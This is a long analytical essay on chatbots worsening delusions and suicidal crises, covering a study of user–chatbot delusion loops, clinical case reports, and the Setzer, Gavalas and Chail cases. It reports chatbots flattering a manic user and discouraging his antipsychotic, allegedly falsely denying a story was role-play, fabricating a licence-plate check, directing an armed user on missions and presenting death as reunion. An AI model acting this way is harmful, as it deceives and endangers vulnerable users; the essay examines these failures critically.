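The user has a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot has on the user. One delusional message from a typical user raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion from about 7% to 21%. One from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message does so from about 5% to 8%. But the chatbot's effect fades more slowly and overtakes the user's after about two turns. Influence also builds up as messages continue, so it lasts much longer than the effect of any single message. When the chatbot's influence on the user was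 high, it tended to stay above normal for about nine of the user's messages, compared with four of the chatbot's messages when the user's influence on the chatbot was high.

The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's influence on itself, which tended to stay high for about 17 of its messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it. This is to be expected of a model that continues its own text, but it suggests a fault that ordinary sycophancy would not explain. A purely sycophantic chatbot would drop the spies as soon as the user lost interest in them, whereas one that keeps to its own earlier statements may bring them up again.

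When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. They take this as evidence for a loop and against the idea that chatbots merely echo. The evidence is limited, because the test shows that knowing what the chatbot wrote helps to predict what the user writes next, which would also be true if something else affected both, such as a sleepless night or a change of subject. Gemini also saw the three previous messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was, and the statistical model does not allow for labelling errors.

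The direction of the finding is still plausible, and experiments with simpler AI systems are consistent with it. Augustin and colleagues cite work in which a small error of judgement grew more when people interacted with a program than when they interacted with each other. Those participants were making everyday judgements, and nobody has shown that a delusion grows in the same way.

### A case with a transcript

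*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He came to a British emergency department with his partner and a friend after a week of strange behaviour, which began at a recreational event where he took a large amount of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI. Throughout the week he had talked to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to make sense of his drug experience.

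He later gave his doctors the transcript. He first asked about mushrooms and about coping with anxiety after taking them. His questions then became grander, and he asked whether he had completed life, whether he had created a parallel universe, and whether he could become a billionaire by sharing his insights. ChatGPT told him he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and placed him in a lineage of artists and prophets. When he asked what mania was, probably while already in the hospital, ChatGPT answered that people with mania usually lose insight and that his asking was a sign of strength. It told him that his inner awakening could look like mania from outside, and it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason.

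The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had receded. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he was mildly manic again at first and stopped taking olanzapine, but he recovered. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

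Press accounts of such cases generally consist of the most alarming lines and a relative's recollection, whereas a transcript gives the order of events. Here, the drugs came before the grandiose conversation, so the chatbot did not start the episode. The transcript also contains sensible advice that a newspaper might have left out. ChatGPT told the man not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. It agreed with him about the parallel universe only in the sense that his perception had changed. Nothing in the transcript shows him asking for flattery, although he may have done so in another chat that the doctors did not see.

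Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the man's mania, and they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Their case is stronger evidence of a narrower harm, which does not depend on what caused the mania. The man refused treatment he needed, and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

Other published cases are similarly mixed. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, any of which would make a doctor look for a physical illness. The woman who believed she could reach her dead brother relapsed when she went back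 to the chatbot, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication, so the chatbot may not have caused the relapse.

### Cause, trigger or content

One argument against blaming chatbots is that people have long built delusions around the technology of their time. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Later patients believed they were receiving messages from radios, televisions and satellites. Few people now think that radio caused psychosis. It gave people who were becoming psychotic a way to explain what was happening to them. A patient who would once have believed that the BBC was sending them messages may now believe this of ChatGPT.

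Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers. A listener who believes the newsreader is addressing him has to find the secret meaning himself, while a chatbot will find it for him and ask what he has noticed since. Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that this may be a shift from delusions about technology to delusions built together with it. They also state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

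Illness may also come before heavy chatbot use, as Olisaeloka and colleagues stress. People who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from others, sleep badly and search for meaning, and a chatbot is available all night. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission when doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis. Some weeks into treatment, he went from a few hours of games and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot cannot have caused a delusion he already had, but it could have helped to keep him ill, a concern reflected in the report's title.

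Coincidence is also likely because chatbots have so many users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin put at 560,000 people. Even if chatbots had no effect, many users would fall ill in any given week, and some of them would have long, strange chat logs.

A subtler objection is that a chatbot's agreement does not prove that disagreement would have helped, since therapists have long known that telling a deluded person they are wrong often fails. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this, and their model covers only endorsements, not refusals or corrections. But a chatbot could also respond as clinicians do in a crisis, mostly asking what the person believes and how it is affecting them, and only sometimes questioning whether it is true. Marta, for example, could have asked the man how he was sleeping. Even if no reply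 could have argued him out of his belief, supplying the ladder may still have done harm.

These disputes mix three claims that imply different results. A study could follow 10,000 people at raised risk of psychosis for ten years, some of whom use chatbots heavily. If chatbots cause psychosis, a larger share of the heavy users than of otherwise similar people would eventually fall ill. If chatbots only trigger it, the totals may end up about the same, but the heavy users would fall ill earlier, or their episodes would cluster just after periods of intense use. If chatbots supply only the content of delusions, both groups would fall ill at similar rates and times, but the heavy users' delusions would feature AI more often. The study would need records of symptoms and sleep from before the heavy use began, and chat logs to check what the replies contained.

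A randomised trial would be more convincing still. Trying to make people deluded would be unethical, but a company could extend the kind of randomised test that Meta already runs. It could give some users its normal chatbot and others one that leaves a story sooner when they seem frightened, then compare how they fare. Serious episodes are rare, so the trial would need a great many users. It would also need a way to learn what happened to them after they closed the app.

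No study of either kind has appeared. In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published the closest work, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a review of health records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 73 with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of these patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

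Of the 28 people whose psychosis seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of ordinary users. This suggests that people are particularly vulnerable in the early phase of psychosis. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had brought on new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. In six cases the AI had become the object of the delusion, and one case fitted no category.

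These figures are weak evidence that chatbots mostly worsen an illness that is already under way. The raters decided from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had made things worse, so the study assumed an effect in these cases and did not test for one. It also had no comparison group of patients who never used chatbots. The 28 cases are 0.013% of patients, which is probably too low, since most doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots during those years. An earlier review of Danish psychiatric notes, which Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise, found 38 patients with apparent harm from chatbots and has much the same weaknesses.

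Worsening an illness is still a harm. Few would excuse a neighbour whose bonfire aggravated someone's asthma on the ground that the person was already ill. In deciding what makers owe their users, whether a chatbot can cause a new psychosis may matter less than whether it makes an existing one longer, more elaborate or harder to treat.

### Story and flattery

Much of this evidence concerns flattery in ordinary conversation. The man in Shah and Morrin's report never asked ChatGPT to play a character, and the users who believed they had discovered new mathematics thought they were doing mathematics, not taking part in a story. The limited experimental evidence also concerns flattery. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary findings that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain of their opinions. Those findings come from human participants, but they concern ordinary people's ordinary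 opinions.

There is less evidence about personas and stories. About five of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants got into difficulty through fiction, and Mehta and colleagues observe that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play and gradually turn into real belief. These cases show that a delusion can start with a story, but nobody has compared similar users to find out whether stories are more dangerous than, say, chats about physics. Bergson and colleagues had a category for cases in which user and chatbot developed a harmful narrative together, and put no patient in it. This is only weak evidence against the role of stories, because doctors' notes rarely record how a conversation unfolded and each patient could go into only one category.

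Some evidence even counts against the importance of a lifelike character. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers to general-knowledge questions shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious had less effect. But general-knowledge questions are very different from beliefs about love or persecution, and in the chat logs, claims of sentience and declarations of love repeatedly appeared together.

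The best reason to suspect that personas add a risk of their own is that companies train character chatbots to stay in character, which means keeping to what the character has already said and believed. If Marta has said that the van belongs to the other side, she has to keep saying so to stay consistent, and she would be a worse product if she forgot the van by the next morning. Nobody has yet tested whether chatbots that are better at staying in character are also more likely to keep affirming a user's delusion.

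## How talk of suicide is handled inside a fiction

Suicidal intent can be harder to see in a chat than a delusion, which the user usually states at some point, because a story can describe death in many ways without naming it. A character may set out on a last journey, go to join someone she has lost, or accept death as a duty. A user who wants to die can use the same language, knowingly or not, and the chatbot may simply write the next scene.

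The lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Jonathan Gavalas describe two versions of this problem. Most of the public evidence comes from the families, their lawyers, and reporters who read some of the messages, and it has not been tested at trial.

### Death in the language of a story

Suppose the sea story that the woman is writing with Ilse, the navigator, now has an island beyond the fog where the dead live, and her character's brother is there. One evening she types that she is tired and will make the crossing tonight. She may be finishing a chapter, or she may be using the language of the story to tell the chatbot that she means to end her life.

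A keyword filter, which searches messages for terms such as "suicide", would find nothing here because the messages mention only sailing. The company could add "crossing", "home" and "rest" to the list, but the filter would then interrupt many romance and seafaring stories that have nothing to do with suicide.

The model is better equipped than the filter to recognise the metaphor. It has learned from many poems and novels in which a crossing stands for death, so it may well represent that meaning here. But the story has been building up to this voyage for days, and the most likely next line has Ilse getting the boat ready. Recognising the metaphor does not help much if the model treats a death as one more event in the plot.

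A chatbot can also fail to respond properly when a user says plainly that they want to die. Characters in tragedies often say this, and a chatbot that answered each of them with a crisis line would be useless for writing tragedy. A company that hosts such stories therefore has a reason to make its chatbot slower to react to these statements, even though they would matter most outside a story.

Signs of danger are also often scattered across messages. Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that reviews media for families, studied how chatbots respond to teenagers' mental health problems and found "missed breadcrumbs", clear signs of a crisis that the chatbots failed to detect. It attributed this partly to chatbots processing each message independently. A model usually receives earlier messages along with the latest one, but it may still not connect the signs in them. Chatbots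 evidently miss such signs even in ordinary conversation, since the finding did not concern fiction. A story makes them harder to recognise by giving each one an innocent explanation. If the woman mentions that she hasn't slept, Ilse can put it down to the night watch, and if the woman gives away her belongings, Ilse can treat it as something sailors do before a long voyage.

### Sewell Setzer

Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, according to his family's complaint, and died in 2024 at age fourteen. His most intimate conversations were with Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from the television series *Game of Thrones*, whom he called Dany.

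His parents noticed that he had changed but did not know why. The New York Times reported that he withdrew from people, that his grades fell, and that he lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing Fortnite with his friends. In the evenings he went straight to his room and talked to Dany for hours. He wrote in his journal that he liked staying there because "I start to detach from this 'reality'", and that he felt happier and more in love with her.

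In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a United States Senate subcommittee that chatbots had engaged her son in sexual role-play, and that one had presented itself as a psychotherapist and falsely claimed to be licensed. She also testified that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said that it was not human and that he should talk to a person who could help. She said the service had no way to alert an adult. Garcia was then suing the company, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the first failure was that the chatbot stayed in character after he disclosed suicidal thoughts, well before his last night.

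*A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), reposted by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, reproduces the end of the final conversation. Setzer promised Dany he would come home to her. The character replied that she loved him and asked him to come soon. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and she told him to do so. He took his own life shortly afterwards.

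In the romance, a man tells his queen he is coming home, and in almost any love story she would answer with an affectionate yes. For a boy who had spoken of suicide, coming home could also mean dying to be with her, and it is impossible to tell from the words alone which he meant.

Garcia testified that the chatbot urged her son to come home. In the public messages, Setzer used the phrase first and the character repeated it, although earlier messages may have suggested it to him. A model that mirrors its user's language, as Augustin and colleagues describe, would repeat such a phrase even if it had no representation of what he meant. This makes it less likely that the character was proposing suicide, but the reply was no safer for the boy reading it.

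His earlier disclosures may have dropped out of the model's input by the time he asked his question, leaving it only a love scene to continue. That would still be the result of a choice about what the product retains, since a product that retains the details of a courtship could also retain a disclosure. The fault would be more serious if the disclosures were still in the input, because the model would have continued the love scene despite having the material to connect them with his question.

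The exchange may also have been less ambiguous than it looks. Garcia told the senators that her son made other "heartbreaking statements" in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers have read them, but she has not, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. If he said plainly in them what he was about to do, he did not use only coded language.

Turkle and Pataranutaporn argue in *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot* that a chatbot only performs emotion, and that its makers encourage people to believe in it. That is a fair criticism of how companies sell these products. But a person can know that a character is software and still love her, much as readers grieve for people in novels, and can still want to die. A notice that Dany was not real might have told Setzer only what he already knew.

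It is also impossible to say how he would have fared without the chatbot. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* describes him as already struggling with his mental health. Garcia sued in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that a federal judge let most of the claims go forward in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

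### Jonathan Gavalas

Gavalas was 36, lived in Jupiter, Florida, and ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. According to his family, he had no history of mental illness. But he was under heavy strain. His wife wanted a divorce, he faced a domestic violence charge, to which he pleaded not guilty, and the couple had stopped paying their mortgage.

After his death, his father found chat logs that filled 2,000 printed pages. Julie Jargon of the Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts for a March 2026 report, which To Vima republished. Most other accounts rely on the complaint. Of these, the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* dates events most precisely, and it notes that the complaint does not include full transcripts or the context of the conversations.

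#### August: the voice, the upgrade and the persona

He started in August 2025 with ordinary requests about video games, shopping and travel. He also told Gemini about the trouble in his marriage, received sympathetic replies, and later discussed with it whether an AI could be sentient. When he asked about safety guardrails, Gemini replied that it had safeguards to keep their conversations safe and respectful.

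On 12 August he turned on Gemini Live, a voice feature that responds to emotion in the user's speech, and told the chatbot it was "way too real". The next day Google introduced memory that carried over between conversations. Two days later he subscribed for $250 a month to get Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model. Gizmodo's *Google’s Chatbot Told Man to Give It an Android Body* reports that he had first asked whether the upgrade would bring him "true AI companionship", and that Gemini allegedly encouraged him to buy it.

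The family's lawyers treat this as the turning point, but three things changed within four days, so the timing cannot show which of them mattered. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, singled out memory when she spoke to TIME. She said guardrails seem to become more fragile as conversations get longer.

According to the complaint, the upgraded chatbot then adopted a persona that Gavalas had not asked for and talked to him as though they were a couple deeply in love. Accounts differ on where the persona's name, Xia, came from. The Journal and IBTimes UK report that Gavalas chose it, while AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* summarises the complaint as alleging that the chatbot began calling itself Xia and claiming to be a fully sentient superintelligence. If Gavalas chose the name and had already asked about companionship, then he partly requested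 the persona, which would weaken the claim that Gemini imposed a romance on him. It would not make him the author of everything that followed, because asking for a companion does not amount to asking for a conspiracy.

Within days of the upgrade, Gemini was allegedly claiming to deflect asteroids from Earth. Gavalas asked whether this was a role-playing experience so realistic that it made the player question whether it was a game. Gemini answered no, according to the complaint, and described his question as a "classic dissociation response". Dissociation means feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings. Gemini then allegedly encouraged him to overcome the "psychological buffer" that kept him from accepting its messages as real.

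#### September: the missions

By September the chatbot was calling Gavalas its husband, and he had come to believe the two of them were fighting hidden forces that held her captive. It told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset and that federal agents were watching him. When he sent a photograph of a licence plate, it claimed to have looked up the number and matched it to the people following him. The chatbot allegedly made up this result without carrying out a check, whereas Marta, in the invented spy serial, only suggested that a van might have a ladder on its roof.

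Late that month he abruptly quit his job. On 29 September he drove, armed, to a storage centre near Miami's airport because Gemini had told him that a truck would deliver a humanoid robot there for Xia to use as a body. The complaint alleges that Gemini told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he went home. On 1 October Gemini sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code. When the code did not work, Gemini told him that the mission was compromised and that he should withdraw.

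The places were real. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, thinks this strengthened the son's belief, because a missing building might have revealed that the whole thing was a fantasy. The absent truck and the useless code could have done the same, but in a spy story a failed plan can mean that the enemy found out. On the family's account, the truck's absence did not end his belief in the story.

#### The last two days

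With no body available, Gemini presented death as the way for Gavalas to join Xia in a digital existence, and set a countdown. He wrote that he was terrified of dying and worried about what it would do to his parents. The complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged him at every stage, treating his fear as a misunderstanding of death and his worry about his family as a matter of leaving them the right explanation. The transcripts also show that, a couple of times in that final conversation, Gemini told him to seek help and directed him to a suicide hotline. He died at home on 2 October.

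Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Gavalas's family call the period from the first drive to Miami a "four-day descent". Setzer's last public messages never mentioned death, so a better list of keywords might have helped with his question about coming home, though probably not much. A better list could not have been what was missing for Gavalas, because he and the chatbot both wrote explicitly about dying.

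### Flags, reminders and crisis lines

Google's systems seem to have detected some of this. The lawsuit alleges that Gavalas's messages about violence and self-harm produced 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google, and that the company never restricted his account or intervened (Chow, 2026, *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, TIME). According to the Miami Herald's report on the complaint, the flags fell within five weeks, and the account stayed open even after he uploaded pictures of weapons and a video of himself crying.

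The significance of the 38 flags depends on what a flag does, which the allegation does not establish. A flag might alert a member of staff, change how the model replies, or only label a message for later statistics. If flags only label messages, Google would have collected 38 pieces of evidence that nobody read, which is a different failure from reading them and doing nothing.

The complaint's allegations on this point are hard to reconcile. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* quotes the lawyers' allegation that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that no human ever intervened. The claim about detection is consistent with the alleged "sensitive query" flag only if such a flag does not count as detection. The hotline referrals in the transcripts complicate this further, because either a separate safety program or the model itself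 must have prompted them.

The Wall Street Journal later analysed the conversations, and other outlets have repeated its figures. *My Love, My King*, a Gulf News article by Stephen N R, gives the Journal's total as more than 4,700 messages over several weeks, with over 1,000 on some days. *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges*, from the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family's Daily Citizen, reports that Gemini tried to break the fantasy at least 12 times and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline seven times, one of them apparently after he had died. Because all these figures come from one newspaper's count, their repetition does not make them more certain.

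If about half of the 4,700 messages were Gemini's, then roughly one reply in 200 tried to break the fantasy. That proportion alone does not settle much, because one well-timed interruption could matter more than many poorly timed ones. But the figures undercut claims by both sides. The family's lawyers allege that Google designed Gemini to "never break character", but it did break character. Google says Gemini referred him to a hotline "many times", but he can have received at most six of those referrals while he was alive.

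### Google's account and the family's

Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a California federal court on 4 March 2026, in what Fortune (2026) reported was the first lawsuit of its kind over Gemini. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offers its sympathy, concedes that its models are not perfect, and maintains that Gemini made clear it was AI and referred the user to a crisis hotline many times. A Google spokesperson also told TIME that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play.

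| | Google | The complaint | The Journal's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the conversations were | A long fantasy role-play | A delusion that Gemini built and kept going | A scenario that resumed after reminders that it was role-play |
| What Gavalas heard about its being fiction | Gemini clarified that it was AI | He asked in August and Gemini said no | At least 12 attempts to break the fantasy |
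| Crisis help | Many referrals to a hotline | No detection, no escalation, no human intervention | Seven referrals, one apparently after his death |

If Google is right, Gavalas knowingly entered a game, Gemini reminded him several times that it was one, and he chose to continue. Stephen N R gives this some support, writing that Gavalas repeatedly steered the exchanges back into the fiction after Gemini had tried to leave it. On that account he co-wrote the story, which makes it harder to argue that Gemini tricked him into it.

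That still would not mean he was playing at the end. A person can consent to a fiction only while he knows it is one, and he can lose that knowledge without saying so. If a man agrees in August to pretend that agents are following him, but believes it by late September, he has not agreed to be told then that they are parked outside his house. If he were acting out the story with other people, one of them would probably notice the fear in his face or voice and stop the scene. Gemini Live was built to respond to emotion in a voice, but it could respond to fear with a suitably tense reply and continue the scene.

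Each crisis hotline referral in Google's account also makes it harder for the company to maintain that the conversation looked like any other game. Hotlines are for real people, so whenever Gemini offered the number, some part of the system had treated the danger as possibly real, yet the story continued afterwards. Google could answer that automatic referrals are cautious by design and go to many people who are in no danger. That is a reasonable point about a single referral, but it is less persuasive about repeated referrals to a man who was also writing that he was afraid to die.

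If the complaint is right, Gavalas asked whether he was in a role-play and the chatbot told him he was not. Any consent he had given would have ended with that false answer, because it depended on his knowing whether he was in a role-play. This fault is simpler than failing to notice that someone is ill, because a chatbot can truthfully say that it is not deflecting asteroids without diagnosing anyone.

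The alleged reference to dissociation made matters worse because it presented his doubt as a symptom. This gave him a reason to distrust the thought the next time he wondered whether any of this was real. Something similar happened to the man in Shah and Morrin's report, who asked ChatGPT about mania and got a reply that treated his question as a sign that he was well.

The reply does not necessarily mean that anyone at Google wanted to deceive a customer, since characters in thrillers who ask such a question are usually told that it is all deadly serious. But for a user who asked sincerely, the answer was still false.

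The two accounts could both be true, since a conversation of 4,700 messages could include one flat denial and a dozen reminders. Their order would then matter a great deal. If the denial came first, Gavalas read each later reminder already believing that the story was true and that his doubts were a symptom. If he had received clear reminders before he asked, the denial retracted what Gemini had told him. The complaint dates his question to August, but the public accounts do not date most of the reminders.

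The full transcript could resolve much of this, because it would show what Gavalas had written just before each reminder, how soon the story resumed, and whether he or the chatbot resumed it. It is uncertain whether a court will examine it. Google asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability claims. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises the company's July reply, which added that nobody can base such a claim on a "hazard" found in words and ideas. That reply is the latest reported step, and neither filing requires the judge to decide whether Gavalas knew he was in a story.

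### How a story absorbs a warning

In a long conversation, a reminder that interrupts a story has far less influence than the story itself. Gavalas's logs came to 2,000 pages, and the reminders can only have been a few lines of that. After one sober message, the chatbot may still be most likely to continue the story, particularly if the user asks it to.

The user may take the reminder as part of the story. In the story Gavalas was living in, Xia was a conscious being held captive by powerful people, and the chief executive of Google was one of his enemies. Within that plot, the obvious explanation for a message stating that Gemini is only a language model is that her captors are making her say it. No published evidence shows that Gavalas read the reminders this way, but the plot made that reading possible, and a person with a persecutory delusion often treats contrary evidence as part of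 the deception.

Users can misread crisis referrals too. In a story where federal agents are listening, a phone number for discussing one's plans with strangers may look like a trap. Or the user may take the referral for a legal notice and scroll past it to the reply.

The chatbot's behavior after a warning probably matters more than the warning's wording. If Gemini tells a man that none of this is real and then calls him its husband ten minutes later, he has to choose between two statements from the same source, and the second is more recent, more personal and more welcome. He also learns that warnings are temporary, and after the third or fourth he may just wait for the persona to return. Each return to the story then weakens the next warning as well as the last one.

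This is partly conjecture, since no published experiment compares users whose chatbot resumed the story with users whose chatbot did not, but it fits the public record. On Gavalas's last day, Gemini told him there would be "no more detours" and later gave him a hotline.

A user's own disclosures can be mistaken for part of the plot in the same way. The complaint accuses Google of designing Gemini to "treat user distress as a storytelling opportunity rather than a safety crisis". The claim about design is unproved, but stories often show a character afraid before a great deed, and the usual reply is encouragement. A man who tells a chatbot character that he is scared supplies that scene, even if he doesn't mean to.

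Since these cases came to light, Google has announced a redesigned prompt that directs Gemini users to a hotline when a conversation indicates a potential crisis, KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reported. A clearer prompt may well reach some people the old one did not, but it would do less for a user whose chatbot resumes the story as soon as the prompt disappears.

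### Telling a player from a believer

Makers can fairly object that they cannot read minds. Someone enjoying a dark romance and someone planning to die in order to join a character may type identical sentences, and there are far more of the former. A little arithmetic shows how serious the difficulty is, and where it eases. When a company sees a message, the odds that its author is in danger change as follows:

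odds after = odds before × (share of users in danger who would send it ÷ share of players who would send it)

Suppose that one in every 1,000 people writing tragic romances with a chatbot is in danger, and that in a given week 30% of those in danger write a farewell scene. Suppose 20% of the others do too, because farewells are a normal part of the genre. People in danger are then only 1.5 times as likely to write such a scene, so seeing one raises the chance that its author is in danger from 0.1% to 0.15%, which tells the company almost nothing. Now suppose that 20% of those in danger send a photograph from a real place where the character has told them to go, and only 0.1% of the others do. People in danger are 200 times as likely to send one, and the chance rises to about 17%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values. Actions outside the story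 can be much stronger evidence of danger than words that belong to it.

By that measure, Gavalas was much easier to recognise than Setzer was on his last night. Gavalas sent photographs and a video, and told the chatbot that he had gone to the storage centre. Many harmless games, such as treasure hunts, also send people to real addresses, and a player could write that he was standing outside a warehouse while sitting on his sofa. Both points lower the ratio, but they lower it less for a man who is armed and in tears, and a treasure hunt has an organiser who knows it is a game.

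Setzer's final messages contained no such evidence. The useful signal was the earlier disclosure that Garcia describes, made to a character who, on her account, answered without leaving the role. In his case the company did not need to establish whether he believed the fiction was real, because a user who knows he is playing can still be suicidal. That distinction matters for delusions, but for suicide it can distract from the simpler question of whether the person is safe.

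People who know the user well may not recognize the danger much better than the software does. Joel Gavalas remembered his son Jonathan saying that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real. Joel found this odd but not alarming, although the two worked together every day and made pizza on Sundays. Gemini had exchanged messages with Jonathan for only a few weeks, which in some ways put it at a disadvantage. But it had far more evidence of the danger, because it had received every message about the agents, the robot and the countdown, and his father had received none of them.

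To find out whether a user believes the story is real, a chatbot has to step outside the story to ask, and wait for an answer before going back in. If a character asks, the user may answer in character, insisting that everything is real because the scene calls for it. A user who does believe the story may also call it a game in order to be left alone. In August 2025, if the complaint is accurate, Gavalas himself asked Google's chatbot whether it was a game, which suggests he was unsure, since people who know they are playing seldom need to ask.

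## What the companies could have foreseen

The maker of a chatbot might foresee that some users will be psychotic or suicidal, that a chatbot character can make such people worse, or that a particular user is in immediate danger. Lawsuits and newspapers tend to combine these claims, but each needs different evidence.

A company needs almost no evidence to foresee that some of its users will be ill. In a 2018 review, Moreno-Küstner and colleagues found that about four people in 1,000 have a psychotic disorder at any given time. A company with a million ordinary users should expect about 4,000 of them to have one, unless something about the product keeps such people away.

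Nobody has yet run the kind of long study or randomised trial needed to prove that a chatbot character can worsen an illness. But a company can foresee a danger without proof, and a plausible mechanism, a few well-documented cases or a bad test result can give it good reason to look for one. That reason grew much stronger between 2021 and 2025, so it matters who could have known what, and when.

Evidence that a particular user is in danger comes from that person's own messages. Jonathan Gavalas told Gemini that he had driven, armed, to a storage centre, which Google could not have learned from a psychiatric journal. To foresee harm to him, the company needed a way to notice such messages and someone to act on them.

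### Warnings before the first lawsuit

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend he had created on Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan wise. He believed they would be together after death. In October 2023 a judge concluded that he had become psychotic and sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

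Chail's case shows that a companion character could endorse a psychotic man's plan to kill, even when he stated it plainly. He had started planning before he downloaded the app, so the case is not evidence that Sarai gave him the idea. Replika's maker, Luka, was running the service when he sent the messages about his plan. Other companies could learn of them from July 2023, when prosecutors read them out in court.

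Luka received another warning in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka restricted erotic role-play that month, and users were so upset that moderators of their Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. A careful maker could have learned from this that some users depended on a character so much that changing it suddenly was dangerous in itself.

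In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man in his thirties had taken his own life after six weeks of conversations, mostly about climate change, with a character on Chai. His widow shared messages in which the character wrote that they would live together in paradise. She believed he would still be alive without the chatbot, though nobody can verify this. Chai responded by adding a crisis message to the app, so from then on it could not claim that suicidal users were unforeseeable. Its researchers also published their method for making conversations longer that month.

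The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023 asking whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that a chatbot feels like a person even though the user knows it isn't one, and that this tension might feed a delusion. He also made up examples, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. Østergaard had no cases to report, and he called the editorial "guesswork" in the title of a 2025 follow-up. Still, a company could have tested its own chatbot on his examples in an afternoon.

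He was more concerned with how lifelike chatbots are than with their tendency to agree. But in October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, showed that assistants trained on human ratings often tell people what they want to hear, partly because raters sometimes prefer it. Without any new research, the companies could have combined the two papers and concluded that a chatbot that tends to agree with its users, some of whom are deluded, will sometimes agree with a delusion.

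By the end of 2023, the public record included two cases in which a user was to join a companion character after death. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, after a conversation about coming home to such a character.

### What 2024 and 2025 added

OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o included a section on emotional reliance. During testing, the company had noticed people using language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, and called for further study. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI that October. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update, and that summer newspapers began printing long extracts from the chats of people who had become deluded.

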